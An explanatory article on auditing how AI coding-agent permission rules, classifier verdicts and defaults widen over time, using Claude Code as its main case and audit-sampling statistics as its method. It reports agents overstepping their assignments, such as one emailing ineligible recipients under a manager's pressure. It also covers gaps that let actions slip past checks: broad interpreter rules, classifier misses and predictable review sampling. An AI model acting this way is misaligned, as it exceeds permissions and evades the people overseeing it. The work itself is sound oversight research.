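# Detecting gradual loosening of AI agent permission policies through audit review

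## How an agent's approval rules work and how they widen

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run commands and call other programs over a network. Some of these actions cause irreversible damage, so agent software places a permission system between the model and the tools. Its rules determine which actions run immediately, which need a person's approval and which are blocked. These rules tend to broaden with use, usually in small steps, and an organisation can easily end up with permissions that nobody approved as a whole. Audit review means examining past approvals and rule changes to find this broadening and report it to someone who can accept or reverse it.

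The best-documented case is Claude Code, a coding agent that programmers mostly run in a terminal. Its maker, Anthropic, publishes the syntax of its approval rules and some figures on how people use them. Outsiders cannot check most of these figures.

### What happens when an agent wants to run a command

When an agent proposes to run `npm test`, the usual command for a JavaScript project's tests, the software compares the command's text with three lists of rules. A match with a deny rule blocks the command, a match with an ask rule prompts the user for approval, and a match with an allow rule lets it run without a prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. A company that denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers every command beginning with `aws` in the shell (the program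 that takes typed commands), therefore cannot make an exception for the harmless `aws s3 ls`. Docker's *Permissions*, the manual page for another agent tool, gives the order as deny, allow, ask. An action that matches both an allow rule and an ask rule thus prompts the user in Claude Code but runs without a prompt in Docker's tool, so a team that copied its rules unchanged from Claude Code to Docker's tool would widen them.

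In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before taking any action that no rule matches, except for a built-in set of read-only commands such as `ls` and `grep`. The prompt for `npm test` offers a plain yes, a no, a switch to another mode, and "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". Choosing the last option creates an approval rule, which is a stored rule that lets an agent take a class of actions without asking anyone. The star stands for any text, so this rule covers `npm test` with any arguments; a rule without a star matches one exact command. Claude Code saves the rule in `.claude/settings.local.json` at the root of the repository, and from then on it applies to every session anywhere in that repository. Consent to a file edit, by contrast, lapses when the session ends. If the command is a chain of several commands, choosing "don't ask again" once can save up to five rules.

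An agent's permission mode determines what happens to actions that no rule covers. Manual mode prompts the user to approve or refuse them. `dontAsk` mode refuses every action that would otherwise have prompted the user. `bypassPermissions` mode runs nearly every action without prompting, though deny rules still apply. In auto mode, a second model, called a permission classifier, decides whether each action may proceed.

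Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post of March 2026, explains how that decision is made. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own prose or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue for its action, and hostile text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. A fast first pass answers yes or no and errs towards blocking, then a slower second pass reasons about whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the two passes together blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, they let through 17%, a rough estimate because it represents only about nine cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it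 treated "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of a shared branch.

### From one Python command to nearly any command

A programmer asks an agent for a sales summary. The agent proposes `python scripts/summary.py`, and the programmer reads the script and approves the command. The next day the agent asks to run another script. After a dozen of these prompts, the programmer adds `Bash(python:*)` to the allow list in the settings. The ending `:*` means the same as a space and a star, so the rule matches every command that begins with the word `python`.

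The rule lets the agent run any Python program, although the programmer who wrote it understood it to mean the project's scripts. `python -c` followed by quoted text runs that text as a program, so the rule covers a program that uploads the customer list as well as one that adds up sales. It also covers a program that starts other shell commands, including ones the programmer would have refused at a prompt.

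The other lists give only limited protection. Claude Code splits a chain such as `python a.py && rm -rf build` at the `&&` and requires permission for each half, but it does not do this for commands run inside a Python program. A rule that denies the agent's file tools access to a file of passwords does not stop a Python script from opening that file. Guidance from the University of Vermont describes the built-in file tools and the shell, including the programs it starts, as two paths to the same files, and warns that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. Anthropic points to a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts what a process can reach, as a barrier that covers both paths.

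The "don't ask again" button is only partly responsible for broad rules. According to Anthropic, the prompt offers that option only when it can display everything the option would allow, and the published example, `npm test *`, is fairly narrow. People write many of the broad rules themselves, often because they are tired of the narrow ones. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a post on a personal blog, a developer describes going from more than 80 command patterns, including `Bash(python:*)`, to `Bash(*)`, which matches every shell command, including production deployments. The developer relies on "workflow discipline" to prevent unwanted deployments, meaning that the agent deploys only on explicit request. That may well work, but it is a habit that is not recorded in any settings file.

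### Four routes to a wider permission

Widening here means any change after which the software automatically approves more actions than before. The most visible kind is an addition to the text of the rules, as with the Python rule.

A rule's coverage can also change while its text stays the same. Many agents gain extra tools from MCP servers, add-on programs that follow a common protocol. The rule `mcp__puppeteer__*` approves every tool from the server named puppeteer, including any the maker adds later. `npm test` runs whatever command the project's configuration file lists under "test", and the agent may be allowed to edit that file. A more capable model under the same `Bash(python:*)` rule writes longer and more ambitious programs.

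Classifiers change as well. Anthropic's ran on Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026 and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. Most of the changes Anthropic lists by version number make the classifier stricter. For example, version 2.1.257 began blocking requests for a cloud machine's own credentials. But a change that makes the classifier stricter overall can still make it looser in places. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, which attacked the classifier and then retested it after repairs, using attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The repaired classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This was clearly an improvement overall, but a company whose risky actions resembled that 2% would have lost a protection without changing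 its settings.

A vendor or an administrator can also change a default. Within a year, Claude Code's auto mode went from a research preview to a default setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the preview for Team plans, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported in March that an administrator had to approve it before use. Users on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services at first had to set a special variable to get auto mode, but Anthropic removed that requirement in version 2.1.207. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August unless someone had already pinned another default. Auto mode remained opt-in for Enterprise and API customers for the time being. Version 2.1.283 then made it the default for terminal and VS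 Code sessions on every plan and provider, except for organisations under Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law. On 22 October, Anthropic said that most of its Claude apps would follow within a week on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By 23 November, Ganglani's *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (2026) reported that auto mode had become the default on every Claude Code plan and offered a checklist of settings.

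The new default widened permissions for users who had answered every prompt by hand, since most commands now run without a person answering, but it tightened them for users who began each session in `bypassPermissions`, as happened in 25% of interactive sessions by Anthropic's count. If a user's settings include `Bash(python:*)`, Claude Code sets that rule aside in auto mode, because it would let commands skip the classifier, and restores it when the user leaves auto mode. A programmer who switches to Manual mode to be more careful may therefore revive a permission they granted months earlier and forgot. Anthropic argues that the new default is safer, based in part on an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did.

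The last way approval rules widen is through the habits of the people who approve requests. Anthropic reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts and 61% of the plans that Claude submits before a larger piece of work. The March engineering post gave 93% for prompts, but neither post describes its sample, so the two prompt figures don't establish a trend. A high acceptance rate is also to be expected, since most commands are harmless. Hasty approval widens the rules when a user chooses "don't ask again", starts the next session with prompts switched off, or approves a colleague's addition to a shared settings file without careful review. A hasty yes to a single prompt doesn't count as widening, because a person still answered it.

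An auditor can work from settings files and action logs. Settings files show the current rules, and past versions, if someone kept them, show earlier rules. Action logs show what the agents did. For each permission decision, Claude Code can emit an event with the tool's name, the outcome and the source of the decision. Anthropic lists six values for the source: configuration, a hook (a script that the organisation supplies to check calls), permanent consent by the user, temporary consent, an abort and a rejection. None of these is specific to a classifier's verdict, and the event-specific attributes do not include the rule that matched. Anthropic also explains that the organisation must set up the export before these events reach a central log.

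| Route | Trace in the settings file | Trace in the action log |
|---|---|---|
| The rule text grows | A new or broader line, often in a personal file outside version control | Fewer prompts; new kinds of command that run on the strength of a rule |
| The text stays and its coverage changes | None | Unfamiliar tools or commands under an old rule; perhaps a shift in refusals after an update |
| A default changes | None if the vendor made the change; one altered line if an administrator did | An abrupt fall in decisions by people, from the date of the change |
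| The approvers grow more lenient | None until someone saves a rule | Fewer rejections, more permanent consents, more sessions without prompts |

### The evidence that permissions widen

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. It says that 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% have interpreter rules, such as `Bash(python:*)`, which it considers practically equivalent. It also says "that share" is growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

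The post leaves unclear which share is growing by a point a week. It could be the 49.5% with any handwritten shell rule, the 43% with interpreter rules, or the 48% with a broad rule of either sort. It is also unclear whether the 43% and 48% are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote shell rules. If they are percentages of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a shell rule wrote one that permits nearly anything, and only 1.5% of users stopped at narrow ones. If they are percentages of rule-writers, about 24% of all users have a broad rule. Broad rules are common on both readings. The growth figure is weaker evidence. A point a week would take 49.5% to 100% in about a year, so that rate can hold only for a limited time. New users with different habits would also change the figure even if no existing user changed a setting.

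Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) comes closer to showing change with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave Claude Code full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions. However, the paper compares users at different stages and covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by mid-February, they must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more permissive than the rest from the start, in which case part of the increase reflects which users stayed rather than users changing their behavior.

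Anthropic favours the innocent explanation that users grant more permission as the agent earns their trust. Among its own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude Code asked about everything by default at the time, so some of the change may be users adjusting a cautious setting to their taste. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, against 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, though it allows that they may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favourable reading, noting that even experienced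 users leave more than 90% of steps alone.

The innocent explanation is probably right for many users, but it only explains why an individual loosens the rules. Judging whether the individual's employer would have agreed to the looser rules requires a record of what the employer intended.

### The agreed policy and the deviation rate

The agreed policy is a dated record of what the organisation meant to allow, against which a reviewer can judge approvals. An automatic approval is out of policy if the agreed policy would not have allowed it, whether a rule, a mode or a classifier produced the approval. The deviation rate is the share of automatic approvals that are out of policy.

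The deviation rate does not always track widening. If a programmer adds `Bash(python:*)` and the agent keeps running the same harmless scripts, the set of permitted actions grows enormously but the deviation rate stays the same. The rate rises when the agent uses the new permission for something the policy excludes. It will also jump, without any widening, if an organisation tightens its policy but leaves its rules unchanged.

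A hypothetical company sets a policy on 1 January that its agents may read its repositories and run the projects' own tests and scripts, but may not send company data outside the company, install software that a project does not declare, or alter production systems. Its agents make 50,000 automatic approvals a month. At the start, 1% of these, or 500, are out of policy. This deviation rate then grows by 0.25 percentage points a month, reaching 1 + 0.25*m* per cent after *m* months. If the volume stays constant, there are 1,000 out-of-policy approvals a month after four months and 2,000 after a year. The steady growth is a simplification, since a vendor's new default would raise the rate suddenly.

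The company's permissions can widen without anyone there breaking a rule. In February, a developer saves a Python rule for one repository, as the software permits. In April, the maker of an MCP server adds a tool that posts to outside websites, and an old wildcard covers it. In August, the vendor changes a default, and the administrator reads the announcement and keeps the new setting. The widening is silent in the sense that no step shows the combined effect to anyone with authority over the agreed policy. The individual changes are not secret, and Claude Code even shows a notice the first time its built-in default starts a session in auto mode, though in the terminal it does so only once.

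Claude Code's `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` setting makes the administrators' central file the only source of permission rules. A company that leaves it off lets developers save individual rules for individual repositories, but it has not thereby agreed to let its agents run any program. Nobody asked the developer in February to decide that, and a developer trying to finish a sales summary was not the right person to ask. A company that never wrote a policy down can more plausibly be said to have consented, because no approval can be out of policy and there is no deviation rate to measure.

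An alarm that looks for forbidden actions will also not go off, because the log records all these approvals as accepted. Each month, the hypothetical company has 125 more out-of-policy approvals per 50,000 than the month before. A reviewer who compares each month only with the previous one sees a rise of a quarter of a percentage point each time and misses the three-point rise over the year.

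## The view that auditors should sample past approvals

Many auditors examined every transaction until the early twentieth century, when American companies grew too large for this and auditors began to test a selection. *Audit Sampling* (1992), a guide from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, describes this history and the method that grew from it. An organisation whose agents make 50,000 automatic approvals a month is in a similar position. It can draw some of those approvals at random, judge each against the agreed policy, and use the results to estimate how well the rest comply.

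The main argument for sampling past approvals is that a sample tests what the agents did. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only the record of a run shows what it did. The hypothetical company's permissions widened through a new rule, a new tool and a new default, and only the rule left a trace in its settings files. But all three can lead to approvals in the log that the policy of 1 January would not have allowed. A reviewer who looks for such approvals doesn't have to guess in advance whether a rule, a classifier or a tool has changed. Because the 1 January policy stays fixed, the reviewer also judges December's approvals by the same standard as January's.

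Sampling also remains practical as volume grows. In one of AICPA's worked tables, an auditor needs 93 items whether the population is 5,000 or 100,000, so a company whose agents double their output doesn't need twice as many reviewers. The auditor can also state how far the result might be off, which nobody can do after an informal look through the log.

A sample of past approvals covers only the permissions that agents have used, so a broad rule passes if agents have used it only to run harmless scripts. A defender of sampling can reply that an unused permission has not yet hurt anyone, but that is little evidence that it will stay harmless.

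### The method in financial auditing

Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its section on tests of controls, in which the auditor checks whether a company follows its own procedures, can be applied to agents almost step by step.

The auditor first defines the population, because a sample supports conclusions only about the items that could have been selected. In an example from AICPA, an auditor wants to find goods that a company shipped but never billed. The auditor has to sample the shipments, because those goods don't appear in the bills. For the hypothetical company, the population is every automatic approval in the month, whether it came from a rule, a mode or a classifier. If the log has been filtered to show only approvals from saved rules, a sample from it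 can't reveal the classifier's mistakes.

The auditor next defines a deviation, which AICPA says should be a departure from the procedure the company prescribed. "A paid invoice that has not been stamped 'Paid'" is a deviation if the company requires the stamp. "Lack of effective cancellation of supporting documents" is not, because no procedure mentions it. For an agent, "sent company data to an address outside the company" would correspond to the first example, and "made unsafe use of the network" to the second.

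The auditor then sets a tolerable rate, the highest deviation rate they are willing to accept. The PCAOB suggests that 5% or less may be reasonable when the auditor relies heavily on the control and runs no other tests of it, and 10% or more when other evidence is available. Large firms use similar rates. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) reports a survey of the national offices of six large firms, five of which gave figures. Four of the five used 90% or 90–95% confidence, and the fifth used 60–90%. Their tolerable rates ranged from 5% to 10%, and they nearly always planned their samples expecting no deviations. According to the paper's calculations, these rates imply samples of 22 to 59 items at 90–95% confidence.

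An organisation should be wary of borrowing those rates. In a financial audit, a missing signature is only a warning, because the payment may still be correct and the auditor usually has other ways to check the money itself. If an agent uploads a customer list, though, the harm has already happened by the time an auditor reviews the approval. For the hypothetical company, a tolerable rate of 5% would mean accepting 2,500 out-of-policy approvals a month, five times the number it started with.

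Every item in the period should have a chance of being selected. Random numbers do this reliably, but taking every tenth item can produce an unrepresentative sample if the list has a pattern. The AICPA gives the example of a payroll that lists construction crews of ten with the leader first, so a sample of every tenth name contains either only leaders or none. Agent logs have similar patterns, since many sessions begin with the same few commands.

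It is sensible to have ordinary code draw the sample rather than let an agent select it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, told four models to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, chosen at random. In a batch of 1,008 requests, GPT-6 Sol picked nine, close to the target, while the other three models picked none, two and four. But Sol's choices followed the requests' identifiers. In a second batch, it picked 17 of the 18 requests whose identifiers, read as numbers, fell in the lowest 1% of the range, and none of the other 990. Anyone who knew this pattern and could choose identifiers could have avoided review. When the researchers attached a random number to each request, all four models followed it almost perfectly.

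Finally, the auditor evaluates the sample's deviation rate, which is the best estimate of the population's, and allows for the chance that the two differ. With a tolerable rate of 5%, PCAOB regards a sample of 60 items with no deviations as adequate support and one with two or more as a likely failure. It also tells auditors to consider the nature and cause of each deviation. This matters even more for agents, because a reviewer can trace one out-of-policy approval to the rule behind it, and then find everything else that rule has approved.

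Firms differ on what to do after finding a deviation. Two respondents told Christensen and colleagues that an auditor may double the sample and accept the control if no more deviations turn up. Another said its teams typically don't expand the sample, since they would probably find more.

PCAOB distinguishes sampling risk from nonsampling risk. Sampling risk is the chance that the sample differs from the population, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk covers every other source of error, including an unsuitable test or a reviewer who overlooks a problem in an approval they read, and it would remain even if the auditor read all 50,000 approvals. The formulas below address only sampling risk.

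### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a share *p* of the month's approvals is out of policy. A single random draw is then in policy with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* draws are all in policy with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants a sample large enough that a clean result would be surprising if the true rate were as high as *p*. For 95% confidence, "surprising" means a probability of at most 5%:

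(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 5%, the division gives 58.4, which the auditor rounds up to 59. When *p* is small, 3/*p* is a good mental estimate, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*.

| Deviation rate | Out-of-policy approvals among 50,000 | Clean sample needed for 95% confidence | Chance that a sample of 60 is clean anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
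| 10% | 5,000 | 29 | 0.2% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 59 | 5% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 149 | 30% |
| 1% | 500 | 299 | 55% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 2,995 | 94% |

A clean sample of 60 rules out little, as the last column shows. If 2% of approvals are out of policy, a sample of 60 still misses all thousand of them 30% of the time. At the hypothetical company's starting rate of 1%, a clean sample is more likely than not. A clean sample supports the claim that the rate is below 5%, but someone who reports it as "we checked and found nothing" claims much more. Detecting a rise in the rate over several months is even harder.

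The formula is for an unlimited population, but the company draws from 50,000 approvals without putting any back. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2023), an industrial standard for samples in which no problems are found, uses this formula for very large populations and an exact calculation, based on the hypergeometric distribution, for finite lots. The exact calculation lowers the required sample from 299 to 298, or from 2,995 to about 2,900, which is too small a difference to change anyone's plans.

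A more serious limitation is that the formula assumes zero deviations, while the hypothetical company has 500 in its first month. Suppose the company sets a tolerable rate of 2% and draws 149 approvals. If its true rate is 1%, 78% of such samples will contain at least one deviation, so it will usually fail even though its rate is tolerable. Allowing for some deviations requires a larger sample, and the closer the actual rate is to the tolerable one, the larger the sample must be. At a tolerable rate of 5%, the sample size in AICPA's table rises from 59 when the auditor expects no deviations to 93 when they expect a rate of 1%, 181 at 2% and 361 at 3%. At a tolerable rate of 2%, the company could draw 590 approvals and accept up to six deviations. It would then have about a 5% chance of passing if its true rate were 2%, but it would still fail 38% of the time if its true rate were 1%.

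### Which approvals to draw

A simple random sample gives each approval the same chance, so most of the sample comes from the rules that produce the most approvals. Suppose one widened rule produces 0.2% of the company's approvals, or 100 a month. A random sample of 60 will include any of them only about 11% of the time (1 − 0.998⁶⁰). If the auditor samples each rule's approvals separately, the sample always includes some. But if half of the rule's approvals are out of policy, a single draw will find a violation only 50% of the time, while three draws will find at least one 87.5% of the time.

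Sampling approvals by rule requires a log that shows which rule produced each one. The event-specific attributes of Claude Code's permission events don't include the rule, so the company would have to work it out by matching logged commands against the rules in force on the day of the approval, or group approvals by tool and command instead. Approvals from a classifier don't come from a rule, so they need their own group.

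The auditor can also focus on the riskiest approvals. For tests of monetary amounts, the PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they aren't willing to accept sampling risk, and to sample only the rest. The hypothetical company could read every approval that touched production or contacted a new outside address, and sample the others. This focuses the review on approvals where a single mistake would do serious damage. But it depends on the company's idea of what is risky, and the Python rule looked harmless when the developer saved it.

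A third option is to sample by the age of the rule. New rules have had the least scrutiny, so the auditor draws more heavily from them. This undersamples old rules with new coverage, such as the wildcard that began to approve a posting tool in April. It is better to count a rule's age from the last change in its coverage, and to treat a tool's first appearance in the log as a change. The same reasoning applies to a new default. The AICPA advises auditors to consider separate samples when a company replaces a control during the period, so the company might separately sample approvals from before and after the vendor's August change.

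All of these designs draw some approvals more heavily than others, so the auditor can't simply count deviations and divide by the sample size. PCAOB has auditors project the errors found in each group to that group and then add up the projections. For rates, this means multiplying each group's sample rate by the group's share of all approvals:

estimated deviation rate = Σ (*N*ₕ / *N*) × (*d*ₕ / *n*ₕ),

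where *N*ₕ is the number of approvals in group *h*, *N* is the total, and *d*ₕ is the number of deviations among the *n*ₕ approvals drawn from that group. In an invented month at the hypothetical company, the figures might be these:

| Group | Approvals | Drawn | Out of policy | Projected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules unchanged since 1 January | 40,000 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Rules added or changed since then | 9,900 | 66 | 3 | 450 |
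| The one widened rule | 100 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| All approvals | 50,000 | 166 | 13 | 500 |

The raw deviation rate is 13 out of 166, or nearly 8%, but the weighted estimate is 500 out of 50,000, or 1%. An auditor who reported the raw figure would cause needless alarm, and one who compared it with last month's simple random sample would see a false increase.

The weighted estimate is also uncertain, because the auditor sampled most heavily where trouble seemed likely and so learned least about the unchanged rules, which account for most of the approvals. Finding no out-of-policy approvals in 80 draws from that group is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 3.7%, or nearly 1,500 out-of-policy approvals. A reasonable design takes a random sample of all approvals large enough to estimate the overall rate and adds extra draws from new, risky or rarely used rules to find particular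 faults.

### Incomplete logs

Auditors can only sample approvals that were recorded. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, note that existing records often omit or poorly represent retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. They also prove that if a log's format leaves out one field that a policy depends on, no auditor can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains. For example, if a log records an upload but not its destination, an auditor can't tell from the log whether company data left the company.

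Digital signatures protect only what is in the log. In Zhao's teaching case, which uses invented records, an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three external emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log kept by an agent's own software. A cryptographic chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

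An old remedy in auditing is to compare the agent's log with a record that the agent and its operators don't write, such as the mail gateway's or the cloud provider's, and look for entries that appear in only one. Better still, the auditor can draw part of the sample from the independent record, just as an auditor looking for unbilled goods starts from the shipments. This works for actions that reach outside the machine, but a command that deletes a file on a developer's laptop may leave no independent record. A clean sample of such actions is only as reliable as the software that wrote the log.

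PCAOB tells auditors ordinarily to count an approval they can't judge as a deviation. Zhao would call it undecidable, because something missing from the record may still have happened. If 60 draws produce no clear deviations and three undecidable approvals, the sample's deviation rate is between zero and 5%, and the auditor should report both figures. The higher figure is the right one for deciding whether the company passes, since otherwise a company could improve its results by keeping worse logs. Zhao's approach suits deciding whether a particular developer broke a rule, because a missing field doesn't prove that they did.

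The log does not contain every fact a reviewer needs. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) defines a class of actions that break a rule, such as a limit on who may see a document, when nothing the agent's tools returned mentioned that restriction. A reviewer who reads only the log cannot see the restriction either, so reviewers also need the organisation's own records, including the list of confidential files and the list of people entitled to see them.

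### Disputed verdicts

Competent people disagree about whether an agent's action is a deviation, but sampling theory assumes that someone can tell for each item. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that annotators judging whether customer-service agents had complied with a written policy had a raw agreement of only 65–74%. None of the automated evaluators did better than a rule that labelled every run compliant.

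Other studies report much higher agreement, but their figures need careful interpretation. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a human annotator and an AI judge agreed in 97 of 100 runs on whether the agent had exceeded its authority. In one disagreement, an AI agent had permission to send a booking agent the dates of a user's shows, but it also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. Both understood what had happened, but the human thought it went beyond the permission, while the AI judge saw the extra details as harmless context.

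When violations are rare, high agreement is also easy to get. Two annotators in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) agreed on 27 of 30 runs (90%) from one benchmark, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.52. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning chance-level agreement. A kappa of 0.52 here implies that two people assigning the same mix of labels at random would have agreed about 79% of the time.

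The low deviation rate makes this objection stronger. Suppose a strict reviewer at the hypothetical company catches every improper approval but also wrongly marks 2% of proper ones as out of policy. The company's true deviation rate of 1% will then look like about 3%, and two-thirds of the reported deviations will be false. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but leave it near 3%. ASTM's calculations allow for misclassification, but only when someone can quantify the error rates.

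The usual reply is to write a better policy. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* proposes turning each clause into a test that a program can run on individual events, and separating out the clauses that need interpretation. AICPA told auditors something similar about the invoice stamp. "May not install software that a project does not declare" is easy to convert, since the reviewer can compare the install command with the project's list. It is harder to write a test for "May not send company data outside the company", because someone has to decide whether an error message containing a customer's name counts as company data. The company can have two people judge such cases independently and report how many they disagree on. If the same clause keeps causing disagreements, the policy is probably at fault, and its owner should settle the point in writing.

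However, narrow criteria can miss violations. The annotators in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* agreed only after the researchers restricted the question to outcomes. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the boundaries of an assignment, found 558 runs with violations. A mechanical check of what the agent submitted missed 331 of them. An AI judge found those by reading the whole run, though it can be wrong too. Still, auditors who reach agreement by looking only at results may well agree that a run was acceptable when the agent overstepped its assignment along the way.

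### Breaches that take several steps

An agent can break a policy through a series of actions that each look proper. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) lists several forms, including payments that together exceed a limit no single payment reaches, and permissions that accumulate until the agent makes a decision nobody authorised it to make. An auditor who samples single approvals will pass each step.

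The most detailed example comes from *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026), a study of agents at small firms. In it, an agent worked for a fictional Hong Kong asset manager with 415 synthetic contact records. Its task was to email quarterly results to current clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. Voroshilov varied how well the firm had recorded consent, so 103 people qualified in one version of the records, 14 in another and eight in a third.

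A manager then complained, in three or six messages, that the agent had reached too few people, but never permitted a wider audience. When the agent's instructions stated the three conditions, in all 15 runs it still ran at least one search that dropped a condition. It emailed ineligible people in two of 15 runs after three messages and in four of 15 after six. When the instructions mentioned only "client communications and quarterly reporting", it emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs, and in the largest run it emailed 220 people when only 14 were eligible.

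Each email gave the right return and the right benchmark. Voroshilov concludes that a compliance officer who read the emails would have found nothing wrong, because the breach was in sending them to people outside the permitted audience. This slightly overstates the case against sampling single actions. A reviewer who checked whether the recipient had consented would have caught an improper email without seeing the rest of the run. The searches are a better example, since an agent that collects hundreds of ineligible contacts and then emails none of them leaves nothing improper in the outbox. The study shows that such breaches can happen, but not how often. It covered one invented firm and one task, used one model for nearly all its runs, and relied on its author's scoring alone.

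The natural response is to sample whole sessions. The AICPA calls each item an auditor selects a sampling unit, and tells auditors to choose the unit to suit the control. For example, if a company authorises vouchers that each cover several invoices, the unit is the voucher rather than the invoice. For a policy about what an agent does over a whole task, the unit should be the task or the session.

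Sessions take longer to read than single approvals. In the data used by *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a run averaged about 15 calls. At that length, the hypothetical company's 50,000 approvals come from about 3,300 sessions, and a sample of 60 sessions means reading about 900 approvals. Approvals within a session tend to resemble one another, so the 900 are not independent draws, and the auditor should base the confidence calculation on the 60 sessions.

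The deviation rate also means something different when it is counted by session. If the company's 500 out-of-policy approvals fall at random across sessions, about 14% of sessions contain at least one, and a sample of 60 sessions will almost certainly include one of them. If the approvals come in clumps of ten, only 50 sessions (1.5%) are affected, and a sample of 60 includes one about 60% of the time. The company therefore needs a separate tolerable rate for sessions. Counting by session also raises the false alarm rate. *AgentPolicyForge* notes that if a checker wrongly flags each call with probability *p*, it wrongly flags a session of *n* calls with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A checker that wrongly flags 1% of proper calls will flag about 14% of proper 15-call sessions.

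A compromise that takes less work is to draw single approvals at random and read the session around each one. This favours long sessions, since a session with 30 approvals is twice as likely to come up as one with 15. The auditor can correct for this by weighting each session in inverse proportion to its number of approvals. The auditor will still miss some breaches, because an agent can send out a customer list in small pieces over 20 sessions. Checking a limit on the monthly total requires a running count over the whole log rather than a sample, and a program can keep that count.

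## The view that every rule change should be compared by machine

The hypothetical company's agents make 50,000 automatic approvals a month, but its approval rules may change only a few dozen times. Each change is in writing, so a program can check every one. The program can run before a new rule takes effect, whereas an auditor who samples past approvals finds an improper upload only after the data has left. The program also catches permissions that no agent has used yet, which a sample of approvals can't reveal.

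A program can also compare two versions of the rules without the company having to specify what they should allow. Checking whether a set of rules is correct requires such a specification, which is difficult to write. Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* that people make mistakes in those specifications too.

Some evidence suggests that rule changes deserve this attention. *Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of how administrators dealt with complaints about refused access. In 38.1% of cases, the fix granted too much access and created a vulnerability. The paper attributes such mistakes partly to time pressure, since a user is waiting and the quickest fix is often a broad one. A developer who is tired of an agent's permission prompts has much the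 same reason to choose a broad rule.

### Fingerprints and text comparisons

The simplest check uses a hash, a short string computed from a file. Practically any change to the file produces a different hash. The company stores the hash of its settings on 1 January and recomputes it every night. A mismatch proves that the settings have changed but not how, so a reviewer can't tell a corrected spelling mistake from a new rule.

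*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes an open-source governance layer for agents that starts from such a hash. KYA takes certain fields from an agent's definition, including its standing instructions, model, tools and required human involvement, then writes them in a standard format and hashes them. It leaves out counters and timestamps that change with every run. If the hash differs from the approved one, KYA looks up the approved definition, lists the fields that differ and alerts an operator.

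Publishing the list of monitored fields lets an auditor see what the hash covers. Quadri says there are 18 fields but names 19. None is specifically for stored approval rules, so the company would have to copy its rules into one of the existing fields before KYA could detect a new Python rule.

For every run, KYA also records how much human involvement the agent's definition requires and how much occurs, and it flags agents for which the two differ. Quadri gives the example of an agent that is set to mix human and automatic decisions but runs on its own 90% of the time. This check can detect a change in people's habits even when no setting has changed, but it can't show whether the people who did respond were paying attention.

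Quadri's evaluation tests whether the software runs, not whether it detects widening permissions. KYA completed nine stages on four kinds of database, and one of those stages covered versioning and change detection. The paper's best-known figure, that KYA blocked or flagged 89% of 1,200 hostile probes, is for attacks on running agents. The evaluation reports no rate of missed changes or false alarms for the hash or the check on human involvement.

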